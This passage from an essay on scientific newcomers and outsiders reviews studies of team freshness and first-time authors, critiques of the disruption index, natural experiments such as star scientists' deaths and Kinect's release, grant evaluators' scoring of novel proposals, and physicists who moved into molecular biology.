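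The lower graduation rate of students from other disciplines suggests that the admissions committees had some reason for caution. If the committees had rejected good applicants merely for coming from another discipline, the few they accepted should have been unusually strong and done better than their classmates. However, the same lack of contacts that hurt these students' applications may have made it harder for them to find supervisors and finish their degrees.

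## Teams with new members and the dispute over measuring disruption

Inventors who entered a new field lost less of their patents' value when they worked with experts in it. This suggests that newcomers may do better in teams than alone, but studies of teams define a new member differently. Some count people new to research, and others count people who are merely new to one another. Many rely on the disruption index, and its critics doubt that it measures originality at all.

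### Experience and repeated partnerships

*Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (2005), by Roger Guimerà, Brian Uzzi and colleagues, separates team members' experience in a field from their familiarity with one another. It studies teams that made Broadway musicals and teams that published papers in leading journals of four sciences. In its model, *p* is the probability that a place on a team goes to someone who has already worked in the field, and *q* is the probability that experienced members choose a former partner over an experienced person they have never worked with.

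Guimerà and colleagues estimated both numbers for each journal and compared them with its impact factor, the average number of citations its recent papers receive. In economics, ecology and social psychology, impact factors were higher where *p* was higher and *q* was lower. Journals with high impact factors therefore tended to publish experienced people who had seldom worked together.

Suppose four ecologists have each been publishing for ten years. If they have written all their papers together, their team is high on both measures. If they come from four different laboratories, they are equally experienced but lack the repeated partnerships, and the study's results favour this team. But the results give no reason to replace two of the four with students, because that would lower *p*.

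The study compared journals rather than individual papers, and each field had only a few journals. Editors of leading journals may also prefer authors they have heard of, which would link experience to better journals even if experienced teams did no better work. That preference doesn't easily explain the result for repeated partnerships, since old partners are as well known as new ones.

### How the disruption index works

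Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu and colleagues applied it to papers two years later. Each later paper that cites a given paper or its references falls into one of three groups. Let *i* be the number that cite the paper and none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. Then

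*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers cite our physicist's first biology paper without the physics it built on, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the physics. Her score is (60 − 20)/200 = 0.2. It is positive because most papers that cite hers don't cite its sources. If the physics had been more popular and 1,920 papers had cited only it, her score would have been 40/2,000 = 0.02, even though biologists had treated her paper the same way.

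An Zeng and colleagues used the index in *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research* (2021). They called a team fresh if its members had not published together before. Papers from fresher teams had higher disruption scores and influenced a wider range of subjects, and both associations were stronger in larger teams.

A "fresh" team here is one whose members are new to each other, whatever their experience of the field. Two biologists with thirty years' experience form a fresh team when they write their first joint paper. If two chemists who have always worked together take up biology, their team is not fresh, although both are outsiders there. The study's findings therefore agree with those of Guimerà and colleagues on repeated partnerships, but its main result is not about outsiders.

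Long partnerships may also score low because partners often write a series of papers, and later papers that cite the third are likely to cite the first two as well. Those later papers add to *j*, so the third paper's score falls even if it contains the best idea of the series. New partners have no joint series to cite. Researchers could test this by removing authors' own earlier papers from the references before calculating the index.

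### Teams of first-time authors

*Beginner's Charm*, by Mahdee Kamal and Raiyan Baten, studies people who are new to research. It compares the disruption percentile of more than 29 million articles published between 1941 and 2020 with the share of each article's authors who had no earlier publication. The correlation was 0.107, and it was positive in all eight decades and all 19 disciplines. The share of authors with more than ten years' experience had a correlation of −0.08 with disruption.

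Squaring 0.107 gives 0.011, so differences in the share of beginners account for only about 1% of the variation in disruption. A team one standard deviation above average in its share of beginners would rank about three places higher for disruption in a list of 100.

Kamal and Baten also report rank correlations of up to 1 between the share of beginners and disruption among teams of the same size. These look far stronger because they compare averages. A team of three can have only four shares of beginners, and a rank correlation of 1 means that average disruption rose at each of the three steps. Individual papers still varied widely around those averages.

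Teams with more beginners received fewer citations overall. The most disruptive papers were a partial exception, because among them, teams with more than three-quarters beginners tended to receive more citations the higher their papers scored for disruption.

As a check, Kamal and Baten looked for unusual combinations of journals in each paper's references and concluded that beginners' papers were also more innovative by this measure. However, they used the median score of all the journal pairs in a paper, which Uzzi's own study used to measure conventionality, not novelty. Their result therefore shows that beginners' papers have less conventional grounding, as papers from large pivots do. This may help explain why beginners' papers attract fewer citations.

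### Could the beginners be experienced authors?

Disruption was highest in teams made up entirely of beginners. But students seldom publish research without an experienced co-author, so some of these teams may have included experienced people whom the database failed to recognize.

A bibliographic database has to match papers to people. If it splits a biologist's work between two records, perhaps because she changed her name or moved to another country, the first paper in the second record makes her look like a beginner. The same thing happens if the database doesn't cover the journals that published her earlier papers.

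Kamal and Baten removed authors with at least 1,000 papers, careers of 80 years or more, or more than 50 papers in one year. They also removed beginners with ten or more papers in their first year. These filters mostly catch records that combine several people's papers. When one person's papers are split across several records, each record usually looks like a short, ordinary career, so the filters miss it.

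If the database split records at random, the mistakes would probably make a real link between beginners and disruption look weaker. But papers with badly recorded authors may also have badly recorded references, and missing references can raise a paper's score by lowering *j* and *k*. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 once anyone cites it, if the database calculates a score for it.

Suppose that a tenth of papers have poor records. Half of their authors look like beginners, compared with a fifth elsewhere, and their average disruption percentile is 68, compared with 48 elsewhere. If the share of beginners has a standard deviation of 0.3, these errors alone would produce a correlation of

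(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 20) / (0.3 × 28.9) = 0.06,

where 28.9 is the standard deviation of percentiles. That is more than half the correlation Kamal and Baten found, even though real beginners would have no advantage in this example. Nobody has shown that the errors are this large. Someone could find out by checking a sample of apparent beginners against their CVs, as Hill and colleagues did for ten researchers with very large pivots.

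### Disruption and novelty over a career

*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 12 million individual scientists instead of comparing teams. As they aged, their work became less disruptive but combined ideas in more unusual ways. Its strongest evidence on disruption comes from 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years. In every field, their chance of producing a paper in the top 10% for disruption fell sharply as their careers went on.

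A sample of long careers largely avoids false beginners, because a fragment of someone's record rarely spans 40 years. It also prevents people who leave research early from distorting the comparison between younger and older researchers.

But it ties career age to calendar year. The main data end in 2020, so anyone who had completed 40 years by then had started by 1980. Over these scientists' careers, reference lists grew longer and average disruption scores fell. Unless each paper is ranked only against others from the same year, part of the apparent effect of age could come from a change in how everyone cites.

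Cui and colleagues' result for novelty seems to conflict with the finding in *Beginner's Charm* that teams with more senior authors made more conventional combinations, but the two may be compatible. *Innovation by Displacement*, which shares two authors with Cui and colleagues' study, measures novelty by a paper's most unusual pairs of journals. If Cui and colleagues did the same, a senior scientist's paper could score as novel because it had a few surprising pairs, and as conventional in *Beginner's Charm* because most of its pairs were familiar.

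*资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (王, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. Highly disruptive papers again became rarer as careers went on. But the chance of writing a persistently disruptive paper, one that later work did not displace, rose from about 1% at the start of a career to 2.2% after 40 years. The proportion of disruptive papers that lasted must therefore have more than doubled.

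Older scientists' ideas may have been sounder, or their reputations may have kept people citing their work. Their disruptive papers also attracted more citations and more discussion on social media than comparable papers by younger scientists, according to *Kogenud teadlaste avastused jäävad ajale harvem jalgu*, an article from ERR Novaator, the Estonian public broadcaster's science desk. In mathematics and computer science, by contrast, persistently disruptive papers became less likely over a career.

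Balazs Aczel, a psychologist who commented on the study, pointed out that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to be a co-author for strategic reasons. The list of authors doesn't show whose idea it was, which is a problem for all research on age and teams.

### Objections to the index

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) make the most sweeping criticism of the measure in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They point out that a paper can get a high score with so few citations that nobody would call it revolutionary. If only three later papers are involved, two citing the paper alone and one citing it with its references, the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

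Averaging over millions of papers removes random errors but not bias, and counting the highest disruption scores may favor rarely cited papers. Suppose each paper that cites a given paper has a 50% chance of not citing that paper's references, and no paper cites the references alone. A paper with three citations then has a one in eight chance of the maximum score. A paper with 30 citations has less than one chance in a billion, only because it has more citations. Teams with many beginners receive fewer citations, so this bias could raise their share of very high scores.

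Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed Cui and colleagues' comparison of countries. Cui and colleagues had written that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tended to produce more disruptive work. Iraq and Nigeria were at the top of the data, but the original figure did not label them.

| Country | Papers with a positive score | Average career age of authors (years) |
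|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 57.5% | 5.2 |
| Nigeria | 56% | 5.5 |
| China | 26.9% | 5.4 |

Authors in the three countries had almost the same average experience, so youth can't explain why Iraq's share was twice China's. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged 2,608 authors, compared with 40,348 in the ten lowest. Another possibility is that authors in small or poorly funded systems cite local work instead of internationally known work.

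This is a strong objection to ranking countries by the index. It is weaker against the finding about careers, because a positive score is a much lower standard than a place in the top 10%, and because scientists who spend their careers in one country are compared with themselves. Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the data show only that younger researchers have different referencing practices. That goes slightly too far, since the score also depends on whether later papers cite those references. But the choice of references does affect the score. Beginner-heavy teams cited less popular work, which tends to make *k* smaller and so moves a positive score further from zero.

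Other critics have found problems in the data. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that papers without recorded references had produced the decline in disruption that Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023. Also in 2024, Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that citation inflation, the growth in the number of papers and the length of their reference lists, biases the index.

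A longer reference list can lower a paper's score, as a simple model shows. Suppose a citing paper has a 3% chance of also citing any given reference in the original paper, independently of the others. The chance that it cites none of *r* references is 0.97^*r*. With 11 references this is 72%, so among 100 citing papers we would expect *i* = 72 and *j* = 28, and the score would be positive. With 47 references it is 24%, so the score would be negative, and the paper would count as consolidating instead of disruptive only because it cited more sources.

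### The defenders' replies

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They found that disruption still declined after they excluded papers without recorded references, which is good evidence against the claim that missing references explain the whole decline. They also criticized SciSciNet, the database Holst and colleagues had used, because it contained nearly three times as many papers without recorded references as their own database. This criticism also raises a concern about *Beginner's Charm*, which uses a later version of SciSciNet.

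*Innovation by Displacement* defends the index more broadly, using a survey in which 20 researchers in five countries nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or consolidating. The disruptive papers had an average score of 0.21 and the consolidating ones −0.011. The index separated the groups fairly well, with a randomly chosen disruptive paper scoring higher than a randomly chosen consolidating one about 83% of the time. Nine landmark papers chosen by the editors of *Nature* averaged 0.15.

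This is better evidence than Larrègue and Gingras acknowledge, because experts who had read the papers often agreed with the index. But people nominate papers they have heard of, and the ten most frequently nominated disruptive papers were all among the 0.1% most cited in their fields. A disruption score can be informative when it is based on thousands of citations even if it is nearly worthless when based on three, and most of Kamal and Baten's 29 million papers are closer to three. Larrègue and Gingras also cite a 2026 study by Christian Leibel and colleagues, who found that disruption indices did not correlate with researchers' assessments of their own work.

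*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined the finding about ageing scientists with several citation measures, including one meant to identify papers that become foundations for later work. All of them declined with academic age, the disruption measures most, so the effect of age doesn't depend on one formula. However, the paper also concludes that the disruption index may mostly reflect generalization, in which a paper brings together earlier work in a form that others can reuse. Later papers can then cite the synthesis instead of its sources, even if it proved none of them wrong.

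### Why the index may undervalue outsiders

*Innovation by Displacement* argues that disruptive papers compete with an established idea in the same subject, while papers that connect distant fields usually extend established ideas to new areas. One of its examples is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which has a disruption score of 0.71 and cites only seven works, all standard in mathematics and logic. Turing was 24 and fits Kuhn's description of a young person who knows a field's central problem thoroughly, but not the idea that breakthroughs come from combining distant subjects.

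To test whether unusual combinations themselves lower disruption, the study compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed. When the later version cited a more unusual mix of journals, it tended to have a lower disruption score than the earlier one. Since the people and the basic idea stayed the same, differences between researchers can't explain the lower scores.

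Differences in the number of references might explain the result. Authors often made their work more novel by adding references during revision, and one of the study's examples went from 11 references to 47. In the simple model above, that change is enough to turn a positive score negative. A convincing test would need pairs in which the mix of references changed but the number did not.

The formula also gives lower scores to papers that draw on two fields. Suppose a specialist's paper cites one classic that 5,000 other papers cite, and an outsider's paper cites that classic plus one from another field, which a different 5,000 papers cite. Each new paper receives 1,000 citations, none from papers that also cite either classic. The specialist's paper scores 1,000/6,000 = 0.17 and the outsider's scores 1,000/11,000 = 0.09, although both replaced their sources equally well for the people who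 use them. So a low score for a paper that spans distant fields is weak evidence that its ideas were less original.

### Findings that do not need the index

The dispute over measuring disruption does not affect Guimerà and colleagues' results, which used journal impact factors, or Zeng and colleagues' finding that fresh teams influence more subjects. It does undermine Zeng and colleagues' finding about originality, which relied on disruption. The two unaffected findings give fair support to forming teams of experienced people who have not worked with each other. However, neither study assigned people to teams, and scientists may look for new partners when they already have a promising idea.

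Cui and colleagues also measured the age of the works scientists cite. They examined more than 190,000 teams in which the corresponding author, usually the person responsible for the project, changed between papers. ERR Novaator's *Analüüs* reports that teams cited markedly newer work under a younger corresponding author. Comparing a team with itself rules out many differences between teams as explanations, but a new leader may also bring a new project on a topic with more recent literature.

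Their claim about retirement is weaker. In 1994, American universities lost the power to make professors retire at 70, and Cui and colleagues concluded that this caused American scientists to cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference from Britain was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. In another database, they found that references in papers published from 1995 to 2024 averaged 10 years old for American papers and 9.9 for British ones.

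*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, found that scientists who had younger collaborators, or who changed institutions or topics, cited newer work than their peers did. Fields with a larger share of older scientists took up new topics more slowly. Together with Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding about mixed-age teams in biomedicine, these results suggest that younger colleagues help keep a team up to date. But a team can follow the latest literature without changing its field's basic ideas, and Cui, Wu and Evans say they cannot identify what causes the patterns they found.

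The findings that don't depend on the disruption index are that beginner authors' teams cite less popular work, combine sources less conventionally and receive fewer citations. Most beginner authors are probably students trained in the field they publish in, so we can learn little about outsiders from these findings. *Beginner's Charm* would count an experienced physicist who joined a biology team as a senior author, but Guimerà and colleagues would count her as a newcomer because they counted only work in the field as experience. In their data, teams with more newcomers tended to publish in lower-ranked journals. However, they did not separate newcomers like her from students, whose inexperience could explain the whole association.

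## Experiments and natural experiments on entry into a field

Most of the field changes in publication records were voluntary, so the success of the people who moved is a poor guide to how others would do. A better test is a natural experiment, in which an event opens or closes a field for reasons unrelated to anyone's talent. The best-known study uses the early deaths of eminent scientists. Another such event is the Soviet collapse, which brought mathematicians to the West. In each case, researchers compare the fields or people the event affected with similar ones it did not. They have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, and that the event changed results only by changing who could enter. Changes of field forced by retractions probably violate the second assumption.

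### When an eminent scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. At least 185 of the deaths were sudden.

The study defined a subfield around each paper on which one of these stars was last author in the final five years of life. To find related papers, it used an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, which compares titles, abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers assign. The algorithm does not use citations or co-authorship, so it does not favour the star's own circle. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and so 12 subfields. The one built around his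 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores contained 72 related papers. The study covered 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the year of the star's death.

For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They assigned each of the resulting 31,142 control subfields the date of "death" from the subfield it matched.

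Let *A* be 1 in the years after the death and 0 before it, and let *T* be 1 if the subfield's star really died and 0 for a control. The model for the expected number of papers in a year is

exp(*β*₁*A* + *β*₂*AT* + effects of the subfield, its age and the calendar year).

The coefficient *β*₁ measures changes common to both groups, and *β*₂ measures the effect of the star's death. For papers by people who had never written with the star, *β*₂ was 0.082, an increase of *e*^0.082 − 1, or 8.5% (95% confidence interval about 2.5% to 15%). Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%.

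The star's co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so losing a fifth of those offsets less than a third of the increase among everyone else, although Azoulay and colleagues write that the two changes largely cancel out. Because the counts leave out the star's own papers, they do not show whether the subfield gained overall.

The increase is also relative to a decline. In both groups the number of papers peaked about two years before the death and then fell, but the number from non-collaborators fell more slowly where the star had died. The average subfield had about 3.3 papers a year from non-collaborators, so an 8.5% increase is one extra paper every three or four years.

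The extra papers were concentrated among the most cited. The table ranks non-collaborators' papers against all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Change in the number of papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

The first three changes are within the margin of error. The figure for the top 1% is imprecise too, with an interval from about 17% to 61%, but the pattern across the table is hard to dismiss as chance. As with Shi and Evans' results, though, some of the gain could come from comparing papers across subfields with different citation rates.

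The growth came mostly in papers close to the subfield's central topics. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield increased by about 14%, while those that cited some of its literature did not increase. The entrants were therefore bringing outside knowledge to questions that insiders recognized, much as Ben-David's role hybrids did. But Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the entrants had overturned the subfield's assumptions, which is the much rarer kind of change that Kuhn's claim was about. They describe the changes they observed as many small revolutions within normal science.

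### How far the entrants had come

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield, which suggests that they were not mainly the star's old rivals. The study measured this by the fraction of each author's earlier papers that lay in the subfield. Few of these newcomers can have been beginners, since only 1.2% of the papers in the study had authors who were publishing for the first time.

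But a subfield of 76 papers is tiny. A yeast geneticist with a hundred papers on cell division but none on spores would count as a complete outsider to the subfield on spores. By this standard, complete outsiders wrote about half of all the papers.

The study could also identify authors only if they taught at an American medical school or had a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, so the figures on distance omit, for example, a physicist in a physics department who had no NIH grant. The figures show that the entrants were outsiders to the subfield, but they are no evidence that many were outsiders to biomedicine. Many of these moves may have been small pivots by Hill and colleagues' measure, so the entrants' success is compatible with the pivot penalty.

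### What had kept them out

Few of the stars held posts that would have let them block newcomers' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter people. After the deaths of stars with above-median funding, non-collaborators' papers increased by 17.6%, compared with 1.4% after the deaths of other stars. The star's allies may also have discouraged entry. In the most cited stars' subfields, papers by non-collaborators increased by about 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors had recently served on NIH panels. Where more had served, they fell by an estimated 7.5%, though the true change could be anything from a 23% fall to an 11% rise. Entry was also lower where researchers formed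 a close network or worked on very similar topics, but those differences were not statistically significant.

These comparisons are weaker than the main result, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge. A star's funding and friends aren't random, even if the star's death is close to it. The results on eminence could also arise because a well-funded scientist leaves more unfinished problems and more grant money for others to compete for. People would then have entered because there was room for them, even if nobody had been afraid of the star. Non-collaborators' NIH grants in the affected subfields did rise, by nearly 12%.

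Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an abstract of their working paper that stars hold on to their positions "a bit too long". They did not draw this conclusion in the published version. Its results by age do not fit the idea of elderly scientists clinging to power, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young and the estimate for older stars was small.

The entrants did not publish more in total, either. They wrote more in the dead star's subfield and less elsewhere. Even if the subfield benefited, science as a whole may have gained little, because the papers they would have written elsewhere might have been just as good.

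### How evaluators score novel proposals

An outsider willing to challenge a field's leaders usually still needs money. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short, single-author proposals on endocrine-related disease. The organizers recruited 142 of the school's faculty, from inside and outside that area, and gave each 15 randomly assigned proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

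Boudreau and colleagues measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers, using the same cosine formula as pivot size. The most distant evaluator would score the same proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest one would, after allowing for how generous each evaluator was in general. Because evaluators were assigned at random, this is good causal evidence. They attribute the gap to experts noticing more faults.

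The choice of evaluators also affected the order of the proposals. Ranking them by only the closest evaluators' scores moved each proposal an average of 32 places out of 150, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings. Some of this movement must be due to chance, because each proposal's rank was based on fewer scores.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so 33 new pairs would give it a share of one half. They then ranked proposals by this share and, after adjusting for many other features, estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty helped.

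The result for novelty is much less secure than the one for distance. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so the most novel ideas may simply have been worse. Only 689 of the 2,130 scores had the data needed for the adjustments. Those scores came from roughly 50 proposals, at about 14 scores each, which is a small sample for a model that also adjusts for individual keywords. Without adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, which implies a gap of only about 0.3 points.

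The study did not examine applicants' backgrounds, so any conclusion about outsiders is indirect. People who change fields tend to combine ideas in more novel ways, so a penalty for novelty would affect them more. Suppose an outsider's proposal is at the 95th percentile for novelty and an insider's is at the 50th. By the published estimate, the outsider's proposal would score 1.2 points lower (0.45 × 2.7). If its unfamiliar methods also put it 45 percentiles further from the evaluator, it would regain 0.4 points (0.45 × 0.9). The net loss of 0.8 points is more than half the standard deviation of proposals' average scores (about 1.3), so the outsider could easily lose a grant because of it.

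Outside an experiment, evaluators usually know who is applying. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Danielle Li in which NIH committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited the committee's own members, which outsiders may have had less reason to do. Rejection can also end a project. By one estimate, researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

### Which outsiders took up Kinect

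Newcomers can also stay out of a field because they lack a skill. Before 2010, researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had to write their own complex algorithms. In November of that year, Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion-sensing add-on for its Xbox games console, and hackers soon released software that let other devices use it. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, describe how Kinect suddenly automated much of the specialists' work, for reasons unrelated to any researcher's plans.

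Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, studied which outsiders made use of new motion-sensing technology. They matched researchers of similar ability who had never worked on motion sensing, and compared those with varied research records with those who had specialized. The more diversified researchers were more successful at bringing the technology into their work and producing influential results with it.

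This seems to conflict with the evidence from InnoCentive, where people who listed fewer scientific interests were more likely to win. But InnoCentive's entrants were given a problem that somebody else had described, while researchers in 2010 had to see for themselves how Kinect could be useful in their field. Breadth may help people recognize an opportunity, even if depth matters more for solving a problem that has already been defined. Consistent with this idea, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, another study of Kinect, reports that the fall in cost helped specialists from outside motion sensing enter the field by working with generalists.

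Although Kinect became available to researchers at a random time, the variety of their earlier work was not random, and Nagle and Teodoridis could match people only on what their records showed. Curiosity, which the records don't capture, might lead someone both to work on many subjects and to experiment with a new device. Everyone in the comparison was also new to motion sensing, so the study offers no evidence that outsiders did better than insiders.

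Furman and Teodoridis studied both specialists and outsiders. After Kinect's release, both groups published more and moved further from their earlier topics, and the changes were larger among outsiders. One outsider who had studied sound waves began detecting seizures in infants by combining audio with video. But outsiders had more to gain from a device that replaced knowledge they lacked, so the larger changes do not mean that their work was better than the specialists'.

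### Removing a barrier compared with recruiting

Azoulay and colleagues' study is good evidence that a field can lack capable entrants because something deters them. The extra papers published after a star's death were unusually well cited. If earlier entry had depended only on the quality of people's ideas, those who stayed out would have had the weaker ones, and these papers should have been mediocre. The Kinect studies are evidence that technical difficulty can also keep out people who would make good use of a technology.

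Recruits might not do as well as the scientists who entered after a death. Those scientists gave up other work to enter, presumably because they had an idea they thought was worth it. Suppose 100 researchers could enter a field, and ten of them have a promising idea for it. Each of the ten has a 20% chance of an important result, and each of the others has a 2% chance. Removing a barrier might bring in the ten, who would produce two important results on average. Paying all 100 to enter would add only 1.8 more on average, and would lower the success rate from 20% to 3.8%.

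Real recruiters can choose among outsiders, so they could do better than this. But the experiment with grant proposals suggests that choosing well is difficult, since the field's specialists and more distant evaluators ranked the same proposals quite differently. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take qualified outsiders who had applied to enter a field, offer funding to some of them by lottery, and follow both groups for years.

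## Whether outsiders do better in young fields than in mature ones

Kinect opened motion sensing to outsiders by automating part of what the specialists knew. In a young field, the specialists don't yet know much that an outsider would have to learn, so outsiders should do better relative to insiders than they would in a mature field. This reasoning is reasonable, but few studies test it, and the most careful experiment often cited on the question varied something other than the field's maturity.

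### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose a physicist of 35 expects to work until she is 65. She would spend 27% of her remaining career catching up if she moved to a field that takes eight years to learn, but only 3% if the field takes one year. The penalty for switching should therefore be small in a young field, where there is less to learn, and grow as the field matures.

Outsiders have a smaller handicap in a young field, but they won't necessarily do better than insiders, who also have less to unlearn there. Outsiders might do better if they bring a method that suits the new problems, as Ben-David's role hybrids did.

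Jones's model predicts less specialized researchers and smaller teams in young fields, but not necessarily younger researchers. When there is little to learn, students can contribute sooner, but older researchers can also switch into the field easily, so the average age of discoverers could be higher or lower.

A 1972 argument by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton gives a reason to doubt that young fields favor outsiders. They argued that in a highly codified field such as physics, a compact theory summarizes many facts, so a student can reach the frontier quickly. In a less codified field, people pick up scattered facts through experience and find it harder to recognize a real contribution. A young field may have a small literature but no textbook, so experience could count for more than the size of the literature suggests.

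### Physicists in molecular biology

The best-known outsiders in a young field are the physicists who helped found molecular biology. Max Delbrück was a theoretical physicist who became interested in biology through a 1932 lecture by Niels Bohr. In 1935, while still working as a physicist in Berlin, he published a paper on mutation with a geneticist and a radiation physicist. From 1938 he studied how phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, reproduce (Olby 1990, *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*). Emory Ellis, a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was already growing phages and taught him how to work with them. In 1943, eight years after his first paper on genes, Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who had trained as a physician, showed that bacteria become resistant to phages through random mutation.

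Francis Crick took nearly as long. He had a physics degree and had designed naval mines during the war before turning to biology in 1947. He spent two years studying the physical properties of cells, then joined Max Perutz's group in Cambridge and learned protein crystallography. In 1953, at 36 and still a doctoral student, he worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, a biologist whom Luria had trained. They relied on X-ray measurements by Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist. Seymour Benzer, another physicist, spent about four years in other people's laboratories before mapping the inside of a gene.

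These physicists spent four to eight years learning a field with so little to learn because most of what they studied, such as genetics and crystallography, came from older fields. Crick described himself as a mixture of crystallographer, biophysicist, biochemist and geneticist. The literature on phages was small, and Delbrück kept it manageable by persuading colleagues in 1944 to concentrate on the same seven phages. From 1945 he also ran a summer course where physicists could learn the basic techniques in a few weeks. So the young part of the subject was quick to learn, as the hypothesis predicts, but the physicists needed the older fields too.

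Delbrück, a physicist, thought the gene might reveal a new physical principle, as the atom had, but none turned up. His lasting contribution was to bring quantitative experiments and statistical reasoning to the study of a simple organism. This fits better with the explanation that outsiders succeed through their methods than with the explanation that they see past a field's assumptions.

The physicists' success could also be due to new tools, which can produce discoveries in a field of any age. *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group* (Creager, 2009) describes how radioisotopes became essential to the life sciences after the war. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used them in 1952 to show that a phage's DNA enters the cell it infects while most of its protein stays outside.

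It is also debatable whether molecular biology was a young field or a neglected part of an old one. Many biochemists considered it part of their subject, and according to Olby, one called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence". But biochemists as a profession had taken little interest in the structure of genes, so the physicists may have succeeded because insiders had neglected an important question.

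In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied how the phage group grew into a specialty. His work on the group also led him to a general account of how scientific communities develop. According to the summary in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a coherent group of researchers attracts students, the students become successful in their own right, and the group spreads to other institutions. Whether this happens depends on whether the group has a research programme, and most groups fail.

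Nobody seems to have counted the physicists who moved into biology and achieved little, so we don't know whether a physicist's chances were better in a young part of biology than in an established one. A historian could begin by tracing the physicists who took the phage course, including those who went back to physics.

### Who enters a field early

Larger studies have examined who enters a field early. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) surveyed neural network researchers and defined pioneers as those who took up the subject before it was widely accepted. Nearly 70% of the 95 academic pioneers began working on neural networks as students, compared with about 54% of the 282 academics who came later. Among those who began after graduating, the average starting age was 34.3 for pioneers and 37.0 for later arrivals.

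But the survey went only to people who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989. Suppose two pioneers entered the field in 1965, one aged 24 and the other 45. By 1989 the first would have been 48 and probably still working, while the second would have been 69 and probably retired. Retirement alone could therefore make the pioneers look younger at entry than they were.

Rappa and Debackere had also suggested that students might take up unorthodox subjects because they know less about prevailing opinion and have no reputation to lose. But students and graduates had very similar reasons for entering. In both groups, pioneers cared more than later arrivals about the intellectual appeal of the subject and less about the opinions of leading researchers. Being a student seems to have had little to do with the willingness to enter early.

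Research on many fields at once has a similar difficulty with missing people. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, followed 72 fields on arXiv and compared papers from the earliest stage of each with papers from its late decline. The results look like a close match for the predictions from Jones's model, with younger authors as well:

| Average | Earliest stage | Late decline |
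|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fields in which an author posted over a career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| How far through their own arXiv papers authors were | 8% | 60% |

However, these fields include combinatorics and materials science, which are much older than arXiv. What counts as their earliest stage is when people began posting papers there. A professor with thirty years' experience who posted her first paper in 1992 would count as at the start of her career. Singh and colleagues could also identify only authors who had supplied an ORCID, a personal identifier launched in 2012. People who had retired by then are mostly missing, so the remaining authors from the 1990s are mainly people who were young at the time. They have also had decades to post papers in other fields.

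The result for the papers themselves doesn't depend on identifying authors. Early papers connected more distant subjects, and this difference had disappeared by the time a field reached its peak. But this result doesn't show whether outsiders made those connections, or how well outsiders did.

Wray's *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields* looked at who succeeded in a new field as well as who entered it. Middle-aged scientists did disproportionately well in early bacteriology, and they were also overrepresented among Kuhn's revolutionaries, so the newness of the field doesn't seem to have favoured the young.

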